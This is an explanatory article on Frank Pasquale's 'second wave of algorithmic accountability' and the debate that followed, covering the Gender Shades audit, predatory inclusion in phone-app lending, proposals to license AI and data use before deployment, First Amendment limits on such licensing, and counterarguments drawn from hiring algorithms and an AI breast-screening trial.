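# Frank Pasquale's "second wave of algorithmic accountability"

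## What Pasquale argued in 2019

Algorithmic accountability is the duty of those who build or use automated decision systems to explain and justify them to someone who can impose consequences. These systems score, rank and sort people. Courts use them in sentencing, employers in hiring, and lenders in deciding who gets credit. In November 2019 Frank Pasquale, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, divided work on the subject into two waves. His short essay *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* appeared on the blog of the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, the home of a movement among American legal scholars. Pasquale describes the first wave as research and advocacy to make existing systems more accurate, fair and transparent. In the second wave, researchers and advocates first ask whether anyone should use a given system at all and, if so, who should govern it.

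Pasquale took the image of waves from the history of feminism. He called the first wave's work "vital", wanted it to "continue indefinitely", and held that a fairer political economy of technology would need both waves.

### Accountability and the first wave

The word "accountability" is loose. The legal scholar Edward Rubin, in *The Myth of Accountability*, compared it to a fashion for colored ponchos, recognizable enough to catch on but vague enough for every designer to sell a different version. Rubin roughly defines it as "the ability of one actor to demand an explanation or justification of another ...", together with the power to reward or punish the second. Pasquale had adopted this definition in *Odd Numbers*, an earlier essay for the magazine Real Life. By this standard, a company that publishes its error rates but answers to nobody is transparent without being accountable. *Accountable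 Artificial Intelligence* presents information, justification and consequences as a sequence in which each step depends on the one before. People cannot contest a decision if they cannot find out how a system reached it, and nobody can order a remedy for a failure without being able to diagnose it.

According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), the phrase "algorithmic accountability" first gained prominence through a paper by Nicholas Diakopoulos on how journalists might investigate algorithms that affect people's lives. By the time Pasquale wrote, researchers had caught technology companies showing women ads for lower-paying jobs, discriminating against older people and steering users toward extremist content. Exposés had started a public argument about software in criminal sentencing. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists were holding conferences on fairness in machine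 learning, lawmakers were proposing bills on transparency and auditing, and any business or government that announced plans to use AI could expect demands for an audit. As an example of a real change in policy, Pasquale cited the Australian government, which had just reversed parts of "robodebt", a program that used automated calculations to claim money back from welfare recipients.

*Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial face analysis by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), is an example of first-wave work. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a person in a photograph as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one existing test set and 86.2 percent of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.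 These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point clinical scale. Buolamwini and Gebru could then compare darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

The products' overall accuracy was between 87.9 and 93.7 percent, but their error rates varied widely by skin type and gender. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8 percent for Microsoft, 34.5 percent for Face++ and 34.7 percent for IBM, while for lighter-skinned men it was at most 0.8 percent for any product. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but well over half of each product's errors. To check whether poorer photographs from some parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which had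 the most consistent lighting and pose. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors in that subset were on darker-skinned women. These figures describe the products as they were in April and May 2017 and are now out of date.

The audit tested face classification, which infers a trait from a face, rather than facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. Press accounts conflated the two. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), for example, described the project as a finding about "major facial recognition systems". Buolamwini and Gebru left it to further work to establish whether the same gaps appeared in identification, though they cited earlier research in which recognition systems of the kind American police use performed worse on women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30.

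Buolamwini and Gebru also defined accountability more narrowly than Rubin had. For computer vision, they wrote, it means reporting performance by subgroup and "actively working to close performance gaps". That definition includes no one who demands an answer or can punish a bad one. They saw this limit and added that accountability should also include mechanisms for consent and redress, which their paper did not take up. Pasquale's second wave starts roughly with those issues.

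### The four examples

Pasquale illustrates the division between the two waves with four kinds of system. For each kind, the waves lead to different questions about the same product.

| System | First-wave question | Second-wave question |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Does it identify minority faces as reliably as majority faces? | If its owners often use it for oppression, is inclusion the right goal? |
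| Face classification | Is the dataset large and complete enough to support the inference? | Should anyone do this research at all? |
| Mental health apps | Does the language data cover diverse accents and ways of presenting oneself? | Is cheap software displacing skilled professionals too early, and who gains? |
| Lending by phone app | Are scores that draw on "alternative" data biased against some groups? | When does inclusion in the credit system harm the people it includes? |

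The same facts about facial recognition can raise both questions. *Gender Shades* cites a year-long investigation across 100 American police departments, which found that officers were more likely to stop African Americans and to run their faces through recognition searches. Police can thus make frequent use of the software on a group that is scarce in the data engineers use to test it. First-wave researchers see this as a reason to reduce errors, because a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion. Second-wave critics doubt that remedy, because a system that recognizes everyone equally well is a more effective surveillance tool. Pasquale does not insist on a ban here. He also mentions licensing the technology only for "socially productive uses," an idea he later developed into a full scheme.

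Pasquale's objection to face classification covers the research as well as the use. Developers had promoted software that they said could infer sexual orientation, criminal tendencies or mortality risk from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru had already listed some of these efforts, including the Israeli company Faception, which offered to detect a propensity to crime or terrorism, and a 2017 paper on men's sexuality. They noted that governments were among the customers for such software. A statistician can object that a small or partial dataset gives no lasting indication of who will commit a crime. Pasquale accepts this objection but thinks it insufficient. Though he does not spell this out, a developer can answer it by collecting more faces. An objection to the research itself would still apply with a larger dataset, but it needs a separate reason, and Pasquale questions the research without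 giving one.

Other critics at the time raised different objections. Axios quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who called software that predicts things like job performance or reoffending "AI snake oil" because nobody can predict the future. His objection depends on the products not working, while Pasquale's second-wave questions apply even to products that work as advertised.

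Pasquale's claim about mental health apps is a forecast with little support. He names no app and cites no study of one. He worries that the apps may disrupt the market for care before they are good enough, and speed up the replacement of "expert, and empathetic professionals" with software whose main advantage is its low price. Such questions about labor and money were already standard in debates over platforms like Uber, and Pasquale predicted that they would spread through the whole field as critics looked at who benefits from data collection and who bears the burden of it. Making an app understand every accent perfectly would not resolve these questions, and might well speed up the replacement of professionals.

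The lending example has the most evidence behind it. Financial technology firms use other data, such as social media activity, to score people who have no ordinary credit history, and the industry's supporters present this as a way to bring the poor into the financial system. Pasquale points to an Indian app that lowered the scores of people who took part in political activity, and to Kenya, where Kevin Donovan and Emma Park's *Perpetual Debt in the Silicon Savannah* (2019) reported on small phone-app loans that cost "as much as 100 percent annualized", or roughly 8 percent a month before compounding. A Nairobi resident told Donovan and Park that the apps "give you money gently, and then they come for your neck." They also connect the loans with domestic violence and suicide, relying on newspaper reports.

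Pasquale finds the case useful because people borrow when their wages do not cover rent, school fees or a relative's medical bill. Donovan and Park stress that borrowers do not take the loans because they lack information, so better disclosure would not help them much. Debiasing, which means changing data or models so that errors or outcomes differ less between groups, would not help much either. A lender could score all Kenyans without bias and still leave many of them in permanent debt. Pasquale calls this predatory inclusion, bringing excluded people into a system on terms that harm them. He also applies the phrase to facial recognition, where the "reform" is to add more minority faces to a database.

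### Where the argument came from

Pasquale credits Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum with the warning that accountability cannot stop at the first wave, in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published on Medium in December 2018. Nissenbaum had written about "eroding accountability in computerized societies" as early as 1996. The two scholars made three objections to the attention that bias was getting. First, bias is a social problem, so treating it as a computational one hides its causes. Second, reducing bias can backfire, because equalizing the performance of facial recognition helps to perfect "vast instruments of surveillance and classification" and leaves minorities in particular more exposed. Third, the controversy draws attention away from larger questions, above all whether to build the systems in the first place.

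The third objection rests on an argument about bargaining. Companies present the spread of AI as inevitable. Admitting to bias is a small concession that shifts the discussion to how to fix a system and leaves unexamined the larger assumption that we should have it. Any relative gain in "fairness" then counts as a victory, even if it only changes who bears the harm. Powles and Nissenbaum wanted critics to focus instead on the gap between what society loses from automated systems and what their owners gain. They asked which systems deserve to be built, who is best placed to build them, and "who decides?" Pasquale quotes these questions in full, along with their demand for accountability mechanisms that are outside the companies and accessible to ordinary people.

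The three objections are not equally strong. The second holds only where a system does harm by working well. Buolamwini and Gebru mention software that detects skin cancer, and making that more reliable on dark skin hardly makes it a surveillance tool. The events of 2019 count somewhat against the third objection, which is about where attention goes. Axios traced that year's backlash against AI to Buolamwini's bias audit, and reported that campaigners had won bans on facial recognition in San Francisco, Oakland and two towns in Massachusetts. By then Buolamwini was arguing that nobody should use the technology without tight regulation. Measuring bias had evidently not kept her or the campaigners from addressing the bigger question.

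Pasquale's other source is the law-and-political-economy approach, which he names when discussing mental health apps. In *Toward a Manifesto*, the approach's founding statement of November 2017, David Singh Grewal, Amy Kapczynski and Jedediah Britton-Purdy complained that legal scholars writing on contracts, antitrust or consumer protection had come to prize efficiency and neglect distribution. Efficiency in this sense means total gains minus total losses, regardless of who receives them. If a therapy app saves insurers more than it costs therapists and patients, it counts as efficient and the analysis ends there. A scholar of law and political economy would also ask who gained, who lost, and what legal rules gave one side the power to impose the change on the other.

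Britton-Purdy, Grewal and colleagues gave a fuller statement in 2020 in *Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework*, which proposed shifting legal thought from efficiency to power, from neutrality to equality, and from distrust of politics to democracy. They thank Pasquale, among others, for comments on drafts. One of their complaints about constitutional law resembles his complaint about debiasing. They argue that courts and scholars look for narrowly defined differences in how individuals are treated, and so leave economic power alone. Similarly, an engineer who equalizes error rates removes a difference in treatment but does not address who owns the system or whom it serves.

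### From "Odd Numbers" to "largely complementary"

Pasquale had been harder on reformers in *Odd Numbers*, where he argued that the effort to repair algorithms uses up energy that might have gone into rejecting them. In his examples, engineers perfect self-driving cars while public transit is neglected, and opposition to surveillance turns into proposals for facial recognition that works on every face. Developers help people who need payday loans curate their personal data to get a lower interest rate, and few ask whether this self-monitoring is itself a trap. He put much of the blame on scholars' success in getting corporate leaders to listen. Scholars then had to present their work as a way of advancing corporate goals, and investors want the product to spread.

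Pasquale included himself in the criticism. "I have to admit that I have been part of the problem here," he wrote, describing a talk he gave in 2016 on how Uber rates, activates and deactivates its drivers. He had concentrated on fair process, such as whether a driver could contest a rating, and had played down whether there is any limit to the surveillance of workers and how the company and its drivers divide the fares. His example shows how even a sympathetic expert can play down larger questions that nobody has forbidden, because they do not fit the legal frame he is using.

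The dispute in the earlier essay is about whom developers must answer to. Pasquale argued that accountability to engineers will usually mean collecting more data to make algorithms less biased, while accountability to the public may also mean limiting a tool's use or deciding not to develop it. At one roundtable, an organizer reassured corporate guests that "We're not Luddites here". Pasquale responded with the example of a Chinese school that monitored pupils' facial expressions and sent their teachers daily reports on who was paying attention. He did not want that data collected, whatever the benefits, but after a pause the participants went back to discussing reform.

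By November 2019 Pasquale's tone had changed, and he described the two waves as "largely complementary". In his account, first-wave researchers had found and corrected clear faults and made the public aware of AI's limits, while second-wave critics had helped to slow deployment, which gave the reformers "more time and space" for their work. The two essays do not contradict each other, because repair may draw effort away from refusal even while refusal gives reformers more time. The later claim is less well supported. Pasquale gives no instance of a deployment that critics delayed or of a reform that the delay made possible. The bans of that year may be examples of such delays, but he would also need to identify a system that its makers improved during the pause.

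The essay soon had readers outside law. The news aggregator Techmeme listed it that month under the heading *A look at the state of AI accountability research* (2019). In December, Axios cited it in a report on a "critical split" between "bias-fixers" and "bias-blockers", which described the fixers as still the orthodoxy, with most large technology companies among them. Pasquale had drawn a less sharp opposition, describing the two waves as in harmony "at present" and "for now". But he did foresee clashes between those who want to improve the computational evaluation of people and those at least open to ending or limiting it. He expected one side to want more minority faces in facial recognition databases to reduce errors, and the other to resist this as an extension of the harm. More time does not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the same act is an improvement.

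### What the essay leaves unsaid

Pasquale describes facial recognition in terms of "oppression or social stratification" and finance as "predatory, creepy" or "subordinating", but he offers no test for when a system should be refused. Each of his four examples rests on a different ground. Facial recognition is suspect because of how its owners often use it, face classification because of what it is meant to infer, the therapy apps because they displace therapists, and the loans because of their terms. These grounds would lead to different decisions about new cases. Facial recognition that unlocks a phone for its owner oppresses nobody, so a rule about frequent misuse would have to specify how frequent, and by whom. A therapy app for people who would otherwise have seen no therapist displaces no one, so the labor objection hardly applies to it.

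Pasquale also does not say who should apply such a test. Who governs is half of his definition of the second wave, yet he does not assign the decision to a legislature, a regulator, a court or the communities affected. He does not identify who would enact a ban or grant a license. He comes closest when he quotes Powles and Nissenbaum, who want AI systems to be open to challenge by "citizens and representatives of the public interest". He also leaves open whether a company may keep using its system until somebody proves harm, or must wait until it has shown that the system is fit to use.

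## Who should decide, and who must prove the case

In September 2021, Pasquale's *Licensure as Data Governance* proposed that large companies should need a license from a public authority before they collect, analyze or use personal data. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in a series with the LPE Project. Under this kind of ex ante licensing, nobody may use a system until its maker has shown a public body that it meets set conditions. Regulators now mostly rely on ex post enforcement, which allows use until a regulator or court finds a violation. The proposal answers both questions that Pasquale had left open in 2019, since a public authority would decide and the company would have to prove its case.

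### Why consent and penalties fall short

Many privacy laws are based on consent, with each person deciding which companies may have their data. Pasquale objects that companies gather much of the data without any agreement. Google's camera cars, for example, photograph streets without asking anyone's permission. Even when there is an agreement, the company can usually rewrite it, and a person with a job and a family cannot check what thousands of companies are doing.

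People also cannot know what they are giving away. Pasquale cites a program that used only writing samples to predict, with 75 percent accuracy, who would get Alzheimer's disease. Someone who shares an essay online does not expect an insurer to learn their Alzheimer's risk from it. Others may understand the bargain but need the money too badly to refuse. A lender might offer a cheaper car loan to a borrower who lets it copy and resell everything on their phone, and Pasquale sees no natural limit to such trades. His earlier complaint about predatory inclusion also applies, because the borrower's consent does not improve the terms.

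Pasquale thinks penalties after the fact do little better. Regulators lack money and staff, and the largest companies face fines that are "the economic equivalent of a parking ticket". Trade secrecy, nondisclosure agreements and technical complexity hide much of the misuse. He cites the American prescription databases of the 2000s. Patients heard that emergency doctors would use them to avoid dangerous drug combinations. That use brought no quick profit, and the databases became a favored source for insurers looking for reasons to deny coverage.

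A legislature could meet some of these complaints without licensing, by raising fines and hiring more investigators. But larger fines do not help where nobody detects the violation or where money cannot undo the damage. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri, a data protection scholar at Leiden University, add that a late ban can itself do harm. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT, and many users who depended on them suffered distress. Malgieri and Pasquale support the Italian decisions but argue that by then the regulator had only harmful options, whereas a refusal before launch would have left nobody dependent on the product.

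### What a company would have to prove

Under the 2023 proposal, the provider of a high-risk AI system would have to show that it meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability before selling it. Four of these are largely first-wave tests, because an auditor can check whether outsiders can break into a system, whether it treats groups differently, how often it is wrong and whether people can get its mistakes corrected without asking whether anyone should be using it. Appropriateness raises that second-wave question, because a secure, accurate and unbiased system may still serve a purpose that society should reject.

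Malgieri and Pasquale never define appropriateness. For the details, they rely on the principles in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Some of these go beyond the first wave. They take fairness to mean that a system respects people's expectations, does not manipulate them and does not exploit an imbalance of power. Purpose limitation means that a company uses data only for the lawful purpose it declared when collecting them. Neither principle determines which purposes deserve a license. If a lender openly declares that it collects phone data to price loans, an official still has to decide whether loans at 100 percent annual interest are acceptable.

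For Malgieri and Pasquale, explaining a decision means describing how the system reached it, while justifying it requires a norm and proof that the decision conforms to that norm. Without a definition of "appropriateness", a company therefore has no norm to prove conformity with. Pasquale's 2021 essay contains a possible definition, that companies should get more data only if they can show they are using it "to advance human welfare", but this is too broad to apply as it stands. It does not settle whose welfare counts when, for example, a lender correctly turns down a risky borrower, which may protect its other customers but disappoint the applicant. Pasquale concedes in both texts that the grounds for denying a license still need work.

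The burden of proof is much clearer. The GDPR already requires the company that controls the data to show that it follows the regulation's principles. Malgieri and Pasquale read this as a presumption that automated decisions are illegal until the company justifies them. The burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose nobody knows whether a hiring tool disadvantages disabled applicants. Ex post enforcement would leave the tool in use because the regulator could not prove a violation. Licensing would keep it off the market until its maker proved compliance, which gives the maker, who has the data, a reason to pay for the missing study.

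The GDPR itself does not require a company to get approval first, but older European laws sometimes did. Italian law required the data protection authority's prior approval for processing sensitive data, and French law required authorization for some automated uses of genetic or biometric data.

Malgieri and Pasquale also want the company's justification, or a summary of it, open to the public. They criticize the EU's draft AI Act because it required an assessment before sale but kept the technical documents confidential. A job applicant who could read why a company believed its software was fair would have something specific to contest. With publication and the power to refuse a license, the scheme would also satisfy Rubin's definition of accountability.

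Malgieri and Pasquale are less clear about which systems their scheme covers. In most places they limit it to high-risk systems, which they define by the draft AI Act's list of products and fields, including employment, education and policing. Elsewhere they extend it to "all AI systems before their commercialisation", which would require a license even for a spelling checker. Their arguments about hidden and irreversible harm support only the narrower version.

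They suggest starting with the largest companies. For example, a provider might have to demonstrate basic fairness, accuracy and validity once its system is used by or affects more than one million people. This threshold would make the scheme easier to administer, but it weakens the case for acting early. A companion chatbot could reach a million users before its maker had to prove anything, and the regulator would then face the same choice as in Italy. In Pasquale's 2021 version, a company holding sensitive data on more than a million people would similarly have to show basic security before collecting more.

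Malgieri and Pasquale would fund the licensing work with fees, much as the US Food and Drug Administration funds part of its drug reviews by charging the companies that apply. They do not discuss the risk that an agency that depends on applicants for its budget may become reluctant to reject them. They do accept that a company might get a license and then break its promises, so they want audits, renewals and ordinary enforcement to continue afterwards.

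### One inference, two applicants

Malgieri and Pasquale's example of Parkinson's disease shows how the scheme would work. Researchers studied people who had searched Bing extensively for information about the disease, and looked at how they had moved their mouse six months earlier. Machine learning detected tiny tremors, visible only in microsecond differences in speed and motion, that distinguished this group from other users. Most people do not know that a website can record such movements, so they can hardly consent to the inference or defend themselves against it.

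Suppose a health care provider and an insurer both apply to use the same software, with the same error rates, security and procedure for correcting mistakes. Both would first have to show that the tremors predict the disease itself, since people who search for an illness may not have it. If they succeeded, most of the first-wave tests would give both the same result. Malgieri and Pasquale would license the provider to offer early diagnosis and support, but would refuse a license to a company that meant to discriminate against people with the tremor. That company would be barred from making the prediction as well as acting on it, so the regulator would not have to trace every secret use. Researchers could still publish the general finding.

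Malgieri and Pasquale offer two grounds for refusing an applicant. The narrower one is that the applicant intends to discriminate. The broader one, which they take from a 2020 bill by Senator Sherrod Brown, is that the applicant has not demonstrated a personal or public health reason for the inference. The broader ground works better because the applicant has to show such a reason, and the official does not have to uncover an intention that no applicant will admit to. It also gives a usable definition of appropriateness, though only for health data.

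They weigh the power of facial recognition against the seriousness of its purpose. A government might license it for a database of terrorists' faces, but should not license it to catch speeding drivers or people who cheat on benefits. They give no comparable test for hiring or lending.

The example also leaves a practical problem unsolved. Microsoft, rather than a hospital, records how people move a mouse on its search engine. To help patients, the authority would have to let the search company collect the movements and either analyze them or pass them on. It would then have to supervise a chain of companies, some of which might sell the same prediction to other customers.

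### Free speech and the burden of proof

Malgieri and Pasquale expect American companies to argue that analyzing data is speech protected by the First Amendment. They answer that unregulated facial recognition does more to silence people, since protesters may stay at home if police can learn their names and addresses from a face scan. They add that American credit law has long banned the use of race, sex and some other characteristics in scoring. They liken a license to a parade permit, which protects public order without stopping the march. In 2021 an Illinois court took a similar view of a state privacy law in a case against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The judge found the law content-neutral and applied "intermediate scrutiny", a fairly lenient test of whether a restriction is constitutional.

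The parade comparison is only partly convincing. A city may tell marchers when and where to walk, but it may not refuse a permit because of the message on their banners. The Parkinson's rule depends on what an inference reveals and who wants to know it, so a court might well see it as a restriction on content. The Illinois law requires companies to get consent, so a ruling in its favor does not establish that the state may demand a license.

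In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who work at organizations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, look more closely at the constitutional limits on another kind of license, which developers would need before releasing an advanced AI model. They conclude that a carefully written licensing scheme can survive in court. It is unsettled whether the First Amendment applies at all. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss with each other, but not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

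If the First Amendment does apply, a licensing scheme is an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The scheme then needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government has to justify any refusal. Malgieri and Pasquale would instead put the burden of proof on the company. Courts don't require these safeguards for content-neutral rules that regulate only the time, place and manner of speech, so the proposal depends on the parade comparison more than Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge. If the comparison fails, the company no longer bears the burden of proof. The undefined term "appropriateness" would also be hard to defend as a clear standard.

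Mark and Scher think the larger obstacles are in administrative law. Congress would have to pass a new statute, because courts do not let agencies claim such sweeping powers on their own. The usual procedures may also be too slow for AI. Malgieri and Pasquale note that companies could expect far less protection for such "speech" in the EU, Canada and Australia, so the free-speech objection is mainly American.

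### Weak regulators and small firms

Licensing also needs a capable authority, but Pasquale's argument began from the weakness of the existing ones. Malgieri and Pasquale discuss Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius's complaint that the technical standards bodies with a role in the AI Act are not equipped to judge civil rights. They agree that these bodies would need money and powers, but would rely on these bodies until somebody proposes better ones. They therefore concede most of the objection. Their better answer is that the scheme makes the company gather the evidence and keeps the product off the market until the authority decides.

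Even so, someone has to check the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one plan to assess the most advanced models before release, concludes that the requirement would constrain companies only as far as the agency had the capacity to enforce it. An understaffed agency could approve whatever it received, or let applications pile up until companies persuaded politicians to relax the rules. Fees reduce this risk, but the agency would still need expertise.

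On small firms, Malgieri and Pasquale reply that the law can set thresholds by size. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million users in the Union, and California's privacy law applied to companies with data on 50,000 residents. But they concede that a start-up selling software that grades students could do serious harm, so they prefer lighter duties for small firms to a full exemption. They do not say how much lighter those duties should be. A small company that sold Parkinson's predictions to insurers might affect only a few thousand people, but those people would need full protection.

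### A national law in place of consent and lawsuits

A year before Pasquale's licensing essay, the technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy gave a different answer to the same question. In a 2020 article posted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he adopted the second wave by name and applied it to facial recognition. He wanted developers and users to explain why such a powerful tool was a good idea, and he wanted a new law to set up a process for judging particular uses. His main target was the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the law at issue in the Clearview case.

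The act requires private companies to get written consent before they collect or use face images, fingerprints or retinal scans. People can sue for up to $5,000 per violation, so a company with millions of users may owe billions. Facebook had let users opt out of its facial recognition, but the law required it to get their consent first. Facebook argued that this had injured nobody. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2019, and the company agreed to settle for $550 million in February 2020. Plaintiffs then sued Amazon, Google and Microsoft for training their software on photographs that IBM had taken from Flickr. IBM had labeled the photographs to help developers make facial recognition fairer and more accurate.

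MacCarthy thought these suits showed that a consent rule can obstruct the repair of biased systems. He proposed a national law that would override conflicting state laws. A federal agency would enforce it, in place of private lawsuits. The law would let companies train software on people's faces without their consent and would give people no right to opt out, because accurate and unbiased software "seems to be a public good".

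Pasquale and MacCarthy both distrust consent, Pasquale because it protects people too little and MacCarthy because it blocks useful work. MacCarthy's plan would therefore let companies build the technology first and leave society to judge each use later. By then a company has a finished product and a reason to find customers for it, which licensing aims to prevent. MacCarthy does not specify who would have to prove that a use is acceptable. He admits that his plan depends on Congress. If Congress created no way to evaluate uses, he wrote, slowing the technology with billion-dollar lawsuits might be the best of the bad options.

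### Approval before release in Congress

In the US, bills that require approval or testing in advance have so far concentrated on the most advanced AI models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one such bill in 2025. It would require developers above a set level of computing power to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the act as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model.

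The MONITOR Act is one of three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. It would rely on independent organizations to test models, as would Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep the rules that MacCarthy wanted Congress to displace.

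Like Pasquale's scheme, the MONITOR Act requires permission first, but it covers different systems. It applies to advanced models because of what they might be able to do, while Pasquale worried about what companies do to people with much simpler software. A phone app that scores borrowers, or a program that detects tremors in mouse movements, could do all the harm he describes without being an advanced model.

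## The case for repair and for permission by default

Few if any critics have answered Pasquale's 2019 essay by name. The main opposing arguments respond either to the general idea that a system should have to be justified before anyone uses it, or to his book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). They are still relevant to the essay, in which Pasquale asks when society should refuse a system but does not consider what would be lost by refusing it.

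### People as the alternative

If a court or an employer refuses to use an algorithmic system, a person usually still has to decide who gets bail or a job. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that people can be harder to hold to account than software. The paper was published nine months before Pasquale's essay. Its subject is discrimination law, so its argument bears only on the general position.

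An employer accused of favoring men may lie about the reasons for a decision, or may not know them, because people often choose automatically and construct their reasons afterwards. Hiring software leaves more to examine. One algorithm, the "trainer", uses past data and an objective, such as high sales revenue, to produce a second one, the "screener", which scores each applicant. An investigator can check which objective the designers chose and what data they supplied, and can also rerun the screener with one detail of the application changed, which nobody can do with a hiring manager.

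Kleinberg and colleagues make their case conditional on laws that require companies to store their training data and design records and open them to inspection. Without such laws, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Their argument therefore supports regulated use of algorithms and does not justify the secret scoring that Pasquale attacks.

They also cite earlier research on pretrial release in New York. An algorithm that ranked defendants more accurately by risk could in principle allow courts to jail 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would benefit most. But this would happen only if judges followed the ranking and used it to release more people, rather than to reduce crime while jailing as many as before. Someone still has to make that choice, so the question of who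 governs it remains.

In *New Laws of Robotics*, Pasquale replies to the general argument. According to Chad Squitieri's review, *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, he grants that professionals make mistakes but argues that automation carries human errors and biases into the software. He prefers the errors of an identifiable local professional to those of distant engineers, because "distance frustrates accountability". This is only a partial answer, because people may know which judge jailed a defendant and still be unable to find out why.

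### What refusal would cost in breast screening

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening allows a more exact comparison. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with the software and 73.8 percent without it, as Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women without cancer in both groups.

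ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with the software and 262 without it, in groups of almost equal size. At that rate, a health service that screened 100,000 women and refused the software would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening.

The value of finding them is less certain. Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed 82 more cancers in the software group and 93 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were therefore not matched by later diagnoses in the control group. Some might have appeared after the two years, and some might never have made anyone ill. The software clearly helps detect cancer earlier, but these figures do not show how many lives that saves.

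The second-wave objections in the 2019 essay would probably not have blocked this software. It does not oppress patients or trap them in harmful terms, and it looks for what they came to find out. The labor objection comes closest to applying, since interim results showed a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading work. But at least one radiologist still reads every image, and Jessie Gommers said that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". This also satisfies the first of Pasquale's new laws, that AI should complement professionals and not replace them.

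Prior approval does not seem to have been an obstacle either. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the trial's product, Transpara, has US Food and Drug Administration approval and the European CE mark. A licensing law would still have to allow trials, because companies need them to gather the proof required for a license.

A first-wave requirement might cause more delay. The researchers collected no data on race or ethnicity, and they tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country. A strict official could decide that the maker had not proved that the software works equally well for all groups. Waiting for that proof could mean finding fewer cancers in the meantime, a harm that is easy to overlook when the maker bears the whole burden of proof.

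Screening is also an unusually favorable case for AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit on perceptual tasks in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomized trials. A later diagnosis can show that a radiologist missed a cancer. In fields such as teaching, people disagree about what counts as success, and Pasquale treats this as a basic obstacle to automating professional judgment.

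### Who would enforce the new laws

Under Pasquale's other three laws, AI should not counterfeit humanity, should not intensify zero-sum arms races, and must always indicate who created, controls and owns it. Squitieri admires the book but complains that it "offers little detail as to who is to enforce" these laws. Where Pasquale does give detail, he seems to have federal regulators in mind, including independent agencies like those of the New Deal.

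Squitieri thinks Pasquale is inconsistent because he wants many local professionals to exercise judgment, so that a few software companies do not decide everything, but would concentrate government power in Washington. A federal official might classify coal mining or fishing as degrading work that machines should take over, while a local official might know miners and fishermen who value the work. States already license doctors and lawyers, and Squitieri would let them try different rules for AI and copy the ones that work.

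Pasquale's later licensing scheme addresses part of this complaint by giving the decision to a public authority, but it does not settle how to divide power between the federal government and the states. A state medical board can judge how local doctors use a diagnostic program, but it would be wasteful for all fifty states to review the program itself. One solution would be to approve products nationally and let states regulate their use. Squitieri might not object, since he accepts that the federal government is well placed to set uniform standards.

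Critics could also make the opposite objection, that the book is too willing to reform AI they would refuse. Jansen and Pooley come close to saying this in *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, which reviews the book alongside Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*. Crawford's book ends with a call for a "renewed politics of refusal", and they call Pasquale "the reformist" and Crawford "more radical". But they use these labels descriptively and warn that readers could easily exaggerate the difference. They even call Pasquale's preference for tools that assist people "his own version of AI refusal".

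### Innocent until proven guilty

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, opposes making prior government permission the general rule. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he argues against the precautionary principle and does not mention Pasquale. Under that principle, he writes, the law treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent", a phrase he credits to a 2003 article by Henk van den Belt. Thierer would let people try new products by default and deal with harm afterwards through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. The Center for Data Innovation (2018) had also argued against precautionary rules for algorithms.

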